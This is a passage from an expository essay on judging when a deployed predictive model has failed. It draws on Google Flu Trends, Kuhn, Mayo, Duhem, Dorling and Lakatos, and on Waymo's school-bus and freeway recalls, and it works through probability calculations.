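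Many of the chosen searches were a poor guide to this outbreak. According to Cook and colleagues, 48 percent of the search volume in the model concerned complications of flu, such as bronchitis and pneumonia. During the pandemic, people searched for these less than the model implied, but searches for "symptoms of flu" continued to track the official data closely.

Google revised the model in September 2009, using data from the first wave. The new version used about 160 search queries, and queries about flu symptoms made up 69 percent of the search volume, up from 8 percent in the original. It performed well in tracking the larger second wave that autumn. Cook and colleagues concluded that both versions had performed well before and during the pandemic.

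That conclusion depended on the choice of statistic. Cook and colleagues relied mainly on correlation, which measures whether two series rise and fall together, regardless of their levels. Estimates of 2, 3, 4 and 5 percent correlate perfectly with true values of 12, 13, 14 and 15 percent. The original model almost completely missed the spring wave, yet Olson and colleagues found that its estimates explained 91 percent of the weekly variation in the national figures during that wave.

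The choice of weeks mattered too. Cook and colleagues reported a correlation of only 0.29 for the first wave, or about 8 percent of the variation. They left out two weeks around the start of May because of the enormous media attention, and their period began a month earlier. The difference in weeks probably explains most of the gap between 8 and 91 percent.

### Too high in 100 weeks out of 108

The revised model later erred in the opposite direction, although the correlation was again high. In the winter of 2012–13 it estimated that flu-like illness had peaked at 10.6 percent of doctor visits, when the CDC's figure was 6.1 percent. *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* adds that the model placed the peak three weeks late.

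The problem had begun well before that winter. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, report that the model overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. The number of weeks that were too high is a useful statistic for a predictive check. If the errors were noise, independent and as likely to be too high as too low, the probability of at least 100 high weeks would be

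$$\sum_{k=100}^{108}\binom{108}{k}\frac1{2^{108}}\approx 1.2\times10^{-21}.$$

That figure greatly exaggerates the evidence for a permanent bias, because the errors were not independent. If a news story makes healthy people search for flu, the estimates may be too high for many weeks in a row. If the direction of the error were set at random only once every twelve weeks, the 108 weeks would contain nine independent results, and the chance that at least eight were too high would be 10/512, or about 2 percent. The critics who counted the 108 weeks had also chosen the starting date after seeing the data. Being able to choose among a few hundred starting weeks makes a probability of 2 percent unremarkable, though it hardly affects one of $10^{-21}$.

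Dependent errors would still be evidence of a flaw in the model, however. If last week's estimate was too high and this week's probably will be too, the error is predictable, and a good model would already have corrected for it. *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, a follow-up by the same critics, mentions strong evidence that the errors depended on earlier errors and on the season. So either the weekly errors were independent and almost impossibly one-sided, or they were dependent and the model failed to use information that the CDC published every week.

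### Last week's figure did better

Katsikopoulos and colleagues tested the simplest possible use of that information, predicting that this week's share of flu visits will equal last week's official figure. They compared this rule with Google's published estimates from March 2007 to August 2015. Gerd Gigerenzer worked on the study, and *One Data Point Can Beat Big Data*, an excerpt from one of his books published in Behavioral Scientist, adds a useful baseline, the error from always predicting no flu.

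| Prediction for this week | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| No flu visits | 1.8 |
| Google Flu Trends | 0.38 |
| Last week's official figure | 0.20 |

The comparison slightly favors the simple rule because it used the CDC's final figures, which include revisions from late reports. With the figures first published at the time, on the weeks for which they exist, the rule's error rises to 0.27 points and Google's to 0.42, so the rule is still more accurate.

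The main attraction of Google's model was that it might warn of an outbreak before the official data showed it, which a forecast that repeats last week's figure can never do. But the model missed the start of the pandemic, when an early warning mattered most. The searches did contain some useful information, since researchers who combined Google's estimates with older CDC data got smaller errors than from either alone. Google had used the CDC's recent figures only to refit the model from time to time, not to make its weekly estimates.

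Refitting did not help for long. Google updated the model in 2009, 2013 and 2014 and closed the service in 2015. Katsikopoulos and colleagues found that each of the first two versions got worse over time, and that the average error after the 2009 update was 0.38 points, the same as over the whole period. This repeated drift suggests that the model's premise, that a fixed list of searches keeps a stable relation to illness, was wrong. News coverage and changes to Google's search engine can both affect what people search for, and the critics attributed the errors at least partly to the search engine changes. A single change, such as automatically suggesting a search for flu remedies, would look like a local fault, but a company that constantly improves its search engine will keep making such changes. Google never published the full list of searches, so outsiders could not measure how much each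 cause contributed.

The methods for monitoring error rates would have detected the overestimates early, because the correct answers arrived every week. Suppose the gambler from the betting test had bet half their money each week, at even odds, that Google's estimate would be too high. Each high estimate would have multiplied the money by 1.5, and each low one would have halved it. With about 93 percent of weeks too high, the gambler would typically have reached the alarm level of 20 units in nine or ten weeks, around the end of October 2011, more than a year before *Nature* reported the problem in early 2013.

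## Kuhn: when anomalies in science add up to a crisis

Google revised Flu Trends three times before closing it, but kept its basic idea that searches reveal illness. A predictive check can show that such a model fits badly, but not when people should stop repairing it. Scientists have faced the same question about their theories for centuries. Thomas Kuhn, a physicist who became a historian of science, argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that scientists never give up an established theory because of anomalies alone.

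### Paradigms and puzzles

A paradigm is a scientific achievement so convincing that a whole field bases its later work on it. Newton's derivation of the planets' orbits from his law of gravity is an example. Critics complained that Kuhn used the word in too many ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains that he later separated two senses, the achievement itself and everything else that members of a field share, including theories, instruments and standards for a good solution. The second, broader sense is closer to the basic assumptions of a deployed model.

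Normal science is the work scientists do within a paradigm. They measure constants such as the strength of gravity, bring predictions closer to observations and extend the theory to new subjects. Kuhn compared this to solving puzzles, because scientists expect a solution to exist and accept rules about what counts as one. An anomaly is a result that violates expectations based on the paradigm. More precise expectations let scientists notice smaller anomalies.

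### Why an anomaly refutes nothing by itself

Kuhn's argument has five steps.

1. No paradigm solves all its problems. The few that seemed to, such as the geometry of light rays, stopped producing research and became tools for engineers.
2. Each unsolved problem is a mismatch between theory and observation. A supporter can call it a puzzle, and a critic can call it a counterexample.
3. Every theory therefore has counterexamples at all times. If one were enough for rejection, scientists would have to reject every theory they have.
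4. Scientists eventually solve most of these problems within the paradigm, often in ways nobody foresaw. Anyone who stopped to examine each one would get little else done.
5. The anomalies that matter are those that go on resisting the field's best people.

Kuhn's best example of justified patience is the moon. The point where it comes closest to Earth slowly moves around the orbit, and Newton's theory seemed to predict only half the observed motion. Europe's leading mathematicians failed to explain the difference for about sixty years, and some people proposed changing the law of gravity. In 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that the mistake was in the mathematics they had used to apply the law, so the law itself did not need to change.

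Other anomalies disappear when scientists collect more data. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues give the strength of the two false signals from particle physics. The pentaquark claim of 2003 reached 4.6 standard deviations, which chance would produce about once in 470,000 attempts. The 2015 surplus of photon pairs, at an energy of about 750 GeV, reached 3.9, which chance would produce about once in 21,000. But the second figure is local, meaning it applies to one energy chosen in advance. If a surplus at any of 400 energies would have excited physicists just as much, chance would produce at least one that strong in about 2 percent of such searches.

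More data does not expose every false signal. In 2014 the BICEP2 telescope team announced that it had detected gravitational waves from the beginning of the universe, but the signal turned out to come from dust in our own galaxy. Observing the same patch of sky for longer would have made the signal clearer and the mistake more convincing, so researchers needed a separate measurement of the dust.

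### What makes an anomaly serious

Kuhn thought there was probably no general rule for telling which anomalies deserve close attention. He offered three patterns from history.

An anomaly may contradict a fundamental claim. Nineteenth-century physicists thought that light was a wave in an invisible medium, the ether, and tried to measure the Earth's motion through it. They detected none, which they could explain by supposing that moving bodies drag some ether along. Late in the century they accepted James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, which was very hard to reconcile with such dragging. The old measurements, though unchanged, then became a serious problem.

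An anomaly may also interfere with an important application. Errors in Ptolemy's Earth-centered astronomy became urgent in the sixteenth century partly because Europeans wanted to reform their calendar.

Progress in ordinary research may also make an old anomaly harder to ignore. Chemists once explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston, so burned material should weigh less. Wood does, but some metals gain weight when roasted, as a few Islamic chemists had long known. In the eighteenth century, chemists began to weigh things routinely and capture the gases from their experiments, and they found more and more cases of weight gain. Kuhn adds that an anomaly can become pressing just because it has gone unsolved for so long, and that several of these circumstances usually combine.

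A crisis begins when a field loses confidence that its paradigm can deal with such anomalies. Scientists then produce many competing versions of the theory. By the early 1770s there were almost as many versions of the phlogiston theory as there were chemists studying gases, and one proposal was that phlogiston had negative weight. Astronomers who corrected Ptolemy's system in one place tended to find a new error in another, and its complexity grew much faster than its accuracy. The physicist Wolfgang Pauli wrote to a friend that he wished he had been a movie comedian, and shortly afterward Werner Heisenberg pointed the way to modern quantum mechanics.

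A crisis can end in three ways. The old methods may solve the problem after all, the field may set it aside for a later generation, or a rival theory may replace the current one.

### Anomalies that never reach the record

All of this assumes that people notice the anomaly. Kuhn doubted that they always do, and he cited a psychology experiment with playing cards as evidence.

Bruner and Postman (1949), in *On the Perception of Incongruity*, showed five cards to each of 28 students at Harvard and Radcliffe. Between one and four of the five had the wrong color, such as a red six of spades or a black four of hearts. The students saw each card three times for 10 milliseconds, three times for 30, and so on up to one second. After each glimpse, they said what they had seen. A card counted as recognized after two correct answers in a row.

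| | Normal cards | Trick cards |
|---|---|---|
| Average exposure needed | 28 ms | 114 ms |
| Recognized by 350 ms | 100% | fewer |
| Recognized by 1,000 ms | 100% | 89.7% |

The average for trick cards can't be an ordinary mean over all of them, because the tenth that students failed to recognize in a full second would alone add about 100 milliseconds. The researchers probably left those cards out or used another kind of average, so the real difference may be larger than fourfold.

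Of the 28 students, 27 reported a trick card as a normal one at least once, often with confidence. Half of them also saw at least one red trick card as a compromise between red and black, such as a purple six or a black card in red light. Some became confused, and one said, "I don't know what the hell it is now". Students recognized trick cards faster with experience, needing 360 milliseconds for the first, 230 after they had recognized one, and 84 after two or three. Practice with normal cards did not help, which suggests that students improved because they knew trick cards existed.

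The explanation is less certain than the delay. FORRT's replication database entry, *On the Perception of Incongruity*, lists one re-examination, by Horner and Tung in 2011, with a mixed outcome. Their findings were "inconsistent with an interpretation of resistance to incongruities". People may be slow to name something unfamiliar without resisting it. In either case, a hurried observer may record an anomalous card as a normal one.

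Scientific instruments and procedures can hide anomalies in a similar way. Eighteenth-century chemists tested air by mixing two volumes of it with one volume of nitric oxide over water and measuring the remaining gas. Ordinary air left about one volume, and they expected any other gas to leave more. When Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier tested oxygen, about one volume remained, so both took it for a kind of air. Priestley only later tried four times as much nitric oxide and found that almost no gas remained. Kuhn also gives the example of nuclear fission. Researchers who bombarded uranium tested mainly for the heavy elements they expected, and they took almost five years to recognize that they had made much lighter ones.

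A company can lose anomalies in its complaint system in the same way. Suppose staff must file each complaint as a wrong answer, a slow response or a crash, and each category usually gets about 400 a week. Then 30 users report a new kind of problem, and staff spread these reports evenly over the three categories. Each total rises by 10, but chance alone typically moves it by 20, so no control chart or predictive check on those totals would reveal the problem. If the form had a fourth category for complaints that fit nowhere else, and it usually got about four a week, 34 would stand out at once. Showing staff a few examples of misfiled complaints might also help, since people in the card experiment recognized odd cards faster once they had seen some.

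The sepsis model's training data had the same weakness, since a case that clinicians missed could end up among the patients without sepsis.

### Popper's objection and Schindler's reply

The philosopher Karl Popper believed that scientists should constantly try to refute their theories, and that one reproducible anomaly can be enough to reject a theory. Kuhn's normal scientist, who takes the theory for granted, appalled him. Schindler's *Normal Science* quotes him calling such a person "a victim of indoctrination" and saying that this kind of science would be "a danger to science and, indeed, to our civilization".

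Schindler defends Kuhn by arguing that normal scientists have good reasons to stay loyal to their paradigm. It has solved important problems, it continues to solve new ones, and nobody has anything better. They also know about its failures and work on them. For example, if the Earth moves around the sun, as Copernicus proposed in 1543, nearby stars should appear to shift slightly over the year. Astronomers kept looking for this shift until they observed it in 1838, which dogmatic believers would have had no reason to do. Schindler adds that Kuhn never applied the word "dogma" to normal science in his book. Kuhn had used it in the title of a 1961 lecture, but later refused to let anyone reprint the text.

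This is a good defense of patience with a theory like Newton's, but it is less convincing about the attitudes of individual scientists. Schindler asks why dogmatic people would ever switch to a new paradigm, but some of them don't. Priestley, for example, never accepted Lavoisier's account of oxygen. Kuhn observed that the inventors of new paradigms are almost always very young or new to the field, so a field can adopt a new paradigm even if many of its established members don't.

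The defense also depends on a record of success. Newton's theory had one when astronomers were struggling to explain the moon's motion. The first Epic sepsis model had none for the hours before doctors suspected sepsis, because, as far as anyone outside the company knows, its developers had not tested it separately on those hours. A hospital therefore had less reason than the astronomers to assume that the failures would turn out to have an ordinary explanation.

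### Sharp breaks and hindsight

Historians have questioned Kuhn's division of science into calm periods and revolutions. Gelman and Shalizi cite detailed case studies in which sharp breaks are hard to find. They also repeat the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's observation that people who want to keep the division tend to broaden or narrow the meaning of "paradigm". Under a very broad definition, astronomy has had only one paradigm since ancient Mesopotamia (roughly, that many lights in the sky are large, distant objects that move in predictable patterns), while under a very narrow one, every change of mind is a revolution.

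Gelman and Shalizi suggest that revolutions happen at every scale, from one every few minutes while a student works on an exam problem to one every few decades for a major scientific theory. This fits deployed models well, because their false assumptions range from a single missing input to a wrong target. Asking whether "the paradigm" has failed therefore helps little until someone has said which assumption is in doubt.

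Hindsight is a bigger problem for anyone using Kuhn's signs as a warning. Most of his detailed examples of crisis ended in revolutions, and such examples can't show how often the same signs appear when the old theory survives. Suppose that 10 of 100 troubled theories are wrong, and that scientists propose many competing patches for 9 of those 10. If they also do so for 30 of the 90 sound theories, only 9 of the 39 theories with many patches, or 23 percent, are wrong.

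Kuhn anticipated part of this objection. He said scientists can recognize the signs of a crisis, such as competing versions of a theory, open discontent and debates about fundamentals, whether or not a revolution follows. But he admitted that explicit recognition is extremely rare and that a new paradigm often begins to form before the crisis has developed far. Lavoisier, for example, recorded his doubts about phlogiston in a sealed note in 1772, less than a year after the first thorough study of the weight problem.

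The signs have also misled people in both directions. The large, famous discrepancy in the moon's motion came from a mathematical mistake. A much smaller discrepancy in Mercury's orbit caused no crisis, yet it disappeared only when Einstein replaced Newton's theory.

### When failed repairs become evidence

The philosopher Deborah Mayo keeps Kuhn's emphasis on normal science but gives a different explanation of why it works. *Ducks, Rabbits, and Normal Science* (Mayo, 1996) describes normal science as a series of severe tests of small, local hypotheses. Scientists should accept a proposed solution to a puzzle only if it has passed such a test, and they may not rescue a failed solution by changing the puzzle or by blaming the instruments without evidence.

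On this view, failures are informative only if people can find out what caused them. Mayo uses Kuhn's example of astrology. Astrologers had reasonable excuses for wrong forecasts, since few people knew the exact moment of their birth and the tables of planetary positions were inaccurate. But they could not check which excuse explained a particular failure, so a wrong forecast neither improved astrology nor refuted it. An astronomer with a wrong prediction could check the calculation and repeat the observation.

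A crisis is then the point at which scientists have competently tested the ordinary explanations and none has held up. Bayes' rule shows why competence matters. In the earlier example of a model with eight errors in 100 cases, a local fault was five times as likely as a failed assumption. Suppose further evidence has ruled out chance, and engineers now try a repair that would cure 70 percent of local faults. If an assumption has failed, the repair still seems to work 10 percent of the time, by luck. After $r$ failed repairs, the odds of a failed assumption are

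$$\frac15\times\left(\frac{0.90}{0.30}\right)^r.$$

A careless repair that would cure only 20 percent of faults changes the fraction to 0.90/0.80.

| Failed repairs | Probability of a failed assumption, good repairs | The same, careless repairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 17% |
| 1 | 38% | 18% |
| 2 | 64% | 20% |
| 3 | 84% | 22% |

Three careless repairs therefore give a team less evidence than a single good one. The repairs also have to be independent. Three attempts to fix the same suspected bug count as little more than one, because they all fail if the bug is somewhere else.

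Mayo disagrees with Kuhn about what happens next. Kuhn thought that supporters of rival paradigms judge by their own standards, so each side argues in a circle. Mayo replies that both sides share methods that belong to neither paradigm, such as statistics and ways of checking instruments. Scientists who deny a well-tested result to protect their theory are breaking rules that they follow in their everyday work. She argues only that Kuhn gave no good reason to think experiments can never settle such disputes, not that they always do.

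The dispute over the sepsis model gives some support to both. The model looked much better by Epic's definition of sepsis than by the Michigan researchers', largely as Kuhn would have expected. But neither side could easily object to a randomized comparison of deaths with and without the alerts.

### From theories to deployed models

Gelman and Shalizi compare normal science to updating a Bayesian model. An analyst calculating a posterior takes the prior and the likelihood for granted, as a normal scientist takes the paradigm for granted. The analyst then uses predictive checks to look for anomalies, and changes the model when the anomalies become intolerable.

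They even find a small counterpart to Kuhn's claim that terms change meaning between paradigms. Their voting model has a number for each state, called its intercept. If the model assumes that income has the same effect everywhere, the difference between two states' intercepts applies to voters at every income. Once the model lets the effect vary by state, the difference applies only to voters in the middle income group, although the number is still called the intercept.

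But they warn against taking the comparison too far. Kuhn would have counted most changes to a statistical model as ordinary puzzle-solving. He also compared a paradigm change to suddenly seeing a drawing of a duck as a rabbit, whereas a statistician can point to the graph that showed the misfit. The same caution applies to deployed models, since Zillow could discover that its forecasts were too unreliable for its business without overturning anything in economics.

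The philosopher Wesley Salmon went further in 1990 and proposed that scientists could use Bayes' rule to choose between paradigms, with prior probabilities that express preferences such as simplicity. Gelman and Shalizi raise three objections. A paradigm is compatible with many specific theories, which makes its probability even harder to calculate than a single model's. Nobody knows how to turn a preference for simplicity into usable priors. Bayes' rule also cannot raise a probability of zero, so scientists would have needed to give relativity some probability before anyone had thought of it.

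The third objection matters less to a company choosing between two designs it already has. It matters a great deal when the team suspects something is wrong but has no alternative in mind, which is the situation predictive checks are meant for.

Kuhn's description of how scientists investigate a serious anomaly is easier to use. They isolate it, find where the old rules still work, and look for ways to make the failure larger. The Michigan researchers did much the same when they tested the sepsis model on earlier and earlier scores.

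His examples differ from deployed models, though. The moon moved in 1750 as it had sixty years earlier, so each new attempt dealt with the same problem. Customers and patients change, so if a repaired model fails again a year later, the repair may have been good and the data may have drifted since. A team should therefore test each repair promptly before counting it as a failure. Kuhn's anomalies also had to remain unsolved after a whole field of competing experts had worked on them. When a company keeps its model secret, as Google did with its list of searches, a long series of failed repairs may show only that one team has run out of ideas.

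The largest difference is that owners who lose confidence in a deployed model can switch it off without replacing it. According to Kuhn, scientists reject a paradigm only when they have another to replace it, because without one they could not do research. When Michigan turned off its sepsis alerts, however, its doctors went on diagnosing sepsis as they had before the software existed. Astronomers could also wait sixty years for an explanation of the moon's motion without hurting anyone, while a hospital that waits for an explanation may harm patients.

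Kuhn's point still applies in a weaker form, because people still have to make the decisions that the model used to inform. The model's rival is whatever they would use instead, such as a doctor's judgment, last week's flu figure or an older version of the software. A team can measure how well this fallback works before any crisis, then switch the model off as soon as the fallback does better, even if nobody knows why the model is failing. Some owners need to have a fallback ready. Banks, for example, have the regulators' standardized approach, because they can't operate without a figure for their capital.

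## Which assumption to blame: repairs, patches and driverless cars

People who keep a troubled model in use have to decide which part of it to repair. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that a wrong prediction can't settle this for them. An astronomer who predicts where a planet will be tonight relies on a law of gravity, but also on a list of the bodies that pull on the planet, a properly aligned telescope and correct arithmetic. If $C$ is the core assumption, $A_1,\dots,A_n$ are the auxiliary ones and $P$ is the prediction, then

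$$C\wedge A_1\wedge\dots\wedge A_n\Rightarrow P,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \neg P\Rightarrow\neg C\vee\neg A_1\vee\dots\vee\neg A_n.$$

If the planet is somewhere else, at least one assumption is false, but logic alone doesn't show which. Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, quotes Duhem's warning that physicists who are sure which one is false are implicitly trusting all the others, so their conclusion is only as justified as that trust.

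### Two missing planets and a loose cable

In the early nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the orbit astronomers had calculated for it. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England kept Newton's law of gravity and assumed that the list of planets was incomplete. Each calculated where an unseen planet would have to be. Johann Galle, an astronomer in Berlin, received Le Verrier's figures in September 1846 and found Neptune that night, within one degree of the predicted place.

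In 1859 Le Verrier tried the same repair on Mercury. The point where Mercury comes closest to the sun moves around the sun slightly faster than Newton's law predicts. The difference is 43 arcseconds a century, which would take three million years to add up to a full circle. Le Verrier blamed another unseen planet, later named Vulcan, between Mercury and the sun. Astronomers searched for decades, and several reported seeing it, but nobody could confirm a sighting. In 1915 Einstein showed that his new theory of gravity, general relativity, accounted for the 43 arcseconds without an extra planet.

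In 2011, a measurement of neutrinos traveling faster than light seemed to threaten Einstein's theory in turn. The neutrinos appeared to arrive about 60 nanoseconds early after a 730-kilometer journey, mainly because a fiber-optic cable in the timing system was loose. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues add that physicists wanted independent verification from a second experiment, ICARUS. It found that neutrinos on the same route traveled no faster than light.

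Le Verrier's two repairs were about equally reasonable when he proposed them. One succeeded and the other failed because of what astronomers later saw. In all three cases, people settled the question by checking an auxiliary assumption separately.

### Dividing the blame with Bayes' rule

The philosopher Jon Dorling proposed in 1979 that Bayes' rule could divide the blame before anyone has made such a check. Suppose a team believes that its model's core assumption is sound with probability 0.9 and its data pipeline with probability 0.6, and that the two are independent. The team then sees an anomaly, which had a probability of 0.01 if both were sound and 0.5 otherwise.

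| Core | Pipeline | Probability before | Chance of an anomaly | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Sound | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.0054 |
| Sound | Faulty | 0.36 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| False | Sound | 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| False | Faulty | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.02 |

The products add up to 0.2354. The core is sound in the first two rows, so the probability that it is sound is now 0.1854/0.2354, or about 0.79. The probability that the pipeline is sound is 0.0354/0.2354, or about 0.15, so a single anomaly has reduced confidence in the core only a little but confidence in the pipeline by more than half.

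Now suppose engineers check the pipeline and find it sound. Only the first and third rows remain, and trust in the core drops to 0.0054/0.0354, or about 0.15. Trust drops without any new anomaly because the team can no longer blame the pipeline for what it has already seen.

Dorling's own example was a gradual speeding up of the moon that didn't match what astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory. The auxiliary assumption was that tidal friction was too weak to matter. Dorling also started with a probability of 0.9 for the theory and 0.6 for the assumption, but he assumed that the two together ruled the observation out completely. He also assumed that the observation was 50 times as probable if tidal friction mattered as under a rival theory with weak tidal friction. Trust in Newton's theory fell only to 0.897, while trust in the assumption about tides fell to 0.003.

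### Mayo's objection

Mayo replies that the calculation only restates the problem, because people still have to justify the probabilities they use. Swapping the starting probabilities of the theory and the auxiliary moves the blame to the theory. The team's example is equally sensitive to its starting probabilities.

| Trust before (core, pipeline) | Trust after one anomaly (core, pipeline) | Core, once the pipeline is cleared |
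|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.6 | 0.79, 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.6, 0.9 | 0.15, 0.79 | 0.03 |
| 0.9, 0.9 | 0.52, 0.52 | 0.15 |
| 0.99, 0.6 | 0.98, 0.04 | 0.66 |

Mayo also distinguishes between having positive evidence that an auxiliary assumption is false and being unable to rule out that it is. Dorling's 0.003 looks like positive evidence, but the anomaly alone justifies saying only that the assumption could be false. The same is true of the team's 0.15, since nobody had yet inspected the pipeline. Mayo would let the team say only that it can't yet blame the core, because the pipeline would have to pass a severe test first.

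As with failed repairs, the quality of the check matters. If it passes every sound pipeline but also one faulty pipeline in ten, a pass leaves trust in the core at 0.42 instead of 0.15. If it passes half of the faulty pipelines, trust in the core is 0.70 after a pass, so it has hardly fallen.

Mayo is right that nobody can find a loose cable by adjusting priors, and the calculation is most useful for choosing what to inspect first. The table also shows how evidence can settle some disagreements about priors. People who start with 0.6 and 0.9 for the pipeline agree once engineers have cleared it, provided they gave the core the same probability. People who disagree about the core need more anomalies before they agree. With the pipeline cleared, each further independent anomaly divides the odds of a sound core by 50, so a second one would reduce even the 0.66 in the last row to about 0.04.

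### Lakatos's test of a patch

Around 1970 the philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed judging repairs to a theory by their later results. In his account, scientists protect a theory's core by changing the auxiliary assumptions around it, and are entitled to. A good change also leads to new predictions, some of which come true, while a bad one only accommodates the anomaly that prompted it.

Neptune is the standard example of a good patch. The prediction of Vulcan was equally bold, but it failed. In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall tried a different patch for Mercury, suggesting that gravity weakens with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. He chose the number to fit Mercury's orbit, but it later turned out not to fit the moon's.

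Lakatos conceded, as Mayo notes, that scientists can defend any core in this "progressive" way, so a run of good patches doesn't prove that the core is true. He also didn't say how long a run of bad patches should last before people give up on the core.

For a deployed model, the new predictions are the cases that engineers had not seen when they wrote the fix. A patch that handles only the old cases will let the same class of error return. A team can measure this if it counts the errors, $n$, and the occasions on which that error could have occurred, $m$, before and after the fix:

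$$\rho=\frac{n_{\text{after}}/m_{\text{after}}}{n_{\text{before}}/m_{\text{before}}}.$$

A ratio near 0 means the fix also works on new cases, and a ratio near 1 means it achieved almost nothing. Unlike an ablation, this measurement doesn't show what caused the errors.

The team should define the class of error before it releases the fix, and define it by what went wrong on the road or on the screen. If it defines the class by the faulty line of code, no later error can count as a recurrence, because engineers have deleted the line. The "before" period should also be long, since people tend to write fixes after an unusually bad week, and the next week would probably have been better even without the fix.

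The third precaution is to wait long enough before concluding that a fix worked. If an error used to occur on one occasion in 200, there is a 61 percent chance that it won't appear in the next 100 occasions even if the fix is useless. Over 600 occasions, that chance falls to about 5 percent.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo runs driverless taxis in 15 American metropolitan areas. In 2025 some of the taxis began driving past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing, which is illegal because children may be crossing the road.

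Waymo explained the cause in a filing to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had a feature to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated August 20, which reached most cars in mid-September, changed how the software predicted the behavior of other road users. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, and moved the car on. Waymo's engineers found the problem in October while investigating a rise in such incidents. The company updated all 3,067 cars between November 5 and 17. It knew of 12 citations between September 25 and November 14, and of no collisions.

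In December Waymo formally declared a recall, which for software means reporting the defect and the update to the regulator. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) quotes Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, as saying that the company had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers but that its behavior around buses "should be better".

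The violations continued, even though this evidence points to a local fault with a known date, mechanism and repair. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas* gives the Austin school district's count of five violations in November and another on December 1. Some cars may not have had the update in November, but all of them had it by December. The National Transportation Safety Board is examining further incidents in Austin on January 12 and 14, 2026. GovTech published the district's conclusion that the updates "are clearly not working as intended".

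On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the regulator said most of the incidents occurred after Waymo had finished installing it. If the class of error is "drives past a stopped school bus", the first patch failed Lakatos's test. It may still have fixed the fault it was written for, since the later incidents could have had other causes. NHTSA is trying to determine what caused them.

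*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's best reply, which is that the company says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026. That period includes about 20 weeks of school, excluding the summer holidays. At the previous autumn's rate of 12 citations in seven weeks, Waymo would have received about 34. Something has probably improved, perhaps through later updates, but citations would also fall if the police issued fewer tickets or if Waymo's cars kept away from schools when buses were running, as the Austin district had requested. To distinguish these explanations, NHTSA would need to know how often Waymo's cars meet a stopped school bus and how often they pass it.

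### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), another filing by the company, describes what followed. On April 11, 2026, a car in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into a construction zone, and on April 19 five more cars did the same. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where construction was under way.

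The April measures did not prevent a somewhat different version of the same error a month later. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and wrote a much broader patch. The new software was better at recognizing construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other freeway hazards, and slowed the car if it might be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and let remote staff do more to help. Freeway driving resumed from June 25.

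The errors came back. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) describes two events that drew the attention of California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). On November 5, three cars entered a construction closure on Route 101, and the next day a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

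California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the DMV acted because the cars kept entering construction zones despite corrective actions and restrictions. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide.

Waymo's June filing lists 13 entries in about six months of public freeway service, or 2.2 a month. The 11 later incidents came in the four and a half months after service resumed, or 2.4 a month. If the amount of freeway driving stayed the same, the recurrence ratio (the later rate divided by the earlier one) is roughly 1.1, and the June patch had no measurable effect.

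But Waymo has not said how many miles its cars drove on freeways or how many closures they met. If freeway driving had tripled, the same counts would mean that the rate per mile fell by about 60 percent. Both counts may be incomplete, since the June filing mentions "other events" without listing them. The entries were also not independent, because cars with the same software often met the same closure. The 13 entries before the fix came from only three days. The data therefore can't show whether the patch helped a little or not at all, but they show that it didn't solve the problem.

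On November 19 Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes, for which the company had no final remedy. The other came after a collision at an intersection, as Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) explains. A car had followed a police officer's directions until something temporarily hid the officer from view. Waymo had finished updating the software for that problem on November 6.

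Keeping the cars off freeways prevents further entries, but only by excluding the cases where the model fails. Although it is a sensible precaution, it isn't a successful patch by Lakatos's standard, because it makes no new predictions.

### How a good average can hide a recurring error

Waymo's defense is its overall safety record. Potter cites the company's figure of 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the analysis behind that figure covered more than 270 million driverless miles through June. Waymo did the analysis itself, but the advantage would disappear only if the comparison overstated the human crash rate more than fivefold.

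If comparable human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles, they would have 1,080 over 270 million miles, and Waymo's cars would have about 194. If all 13 entries from the spring had ended in injury crashes, Waymo's total would rise to 207 and its advantage would fall from 82 to 81 percent. The autumn incidents came after the analysis ended, and they would not have changed the count because Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from them.

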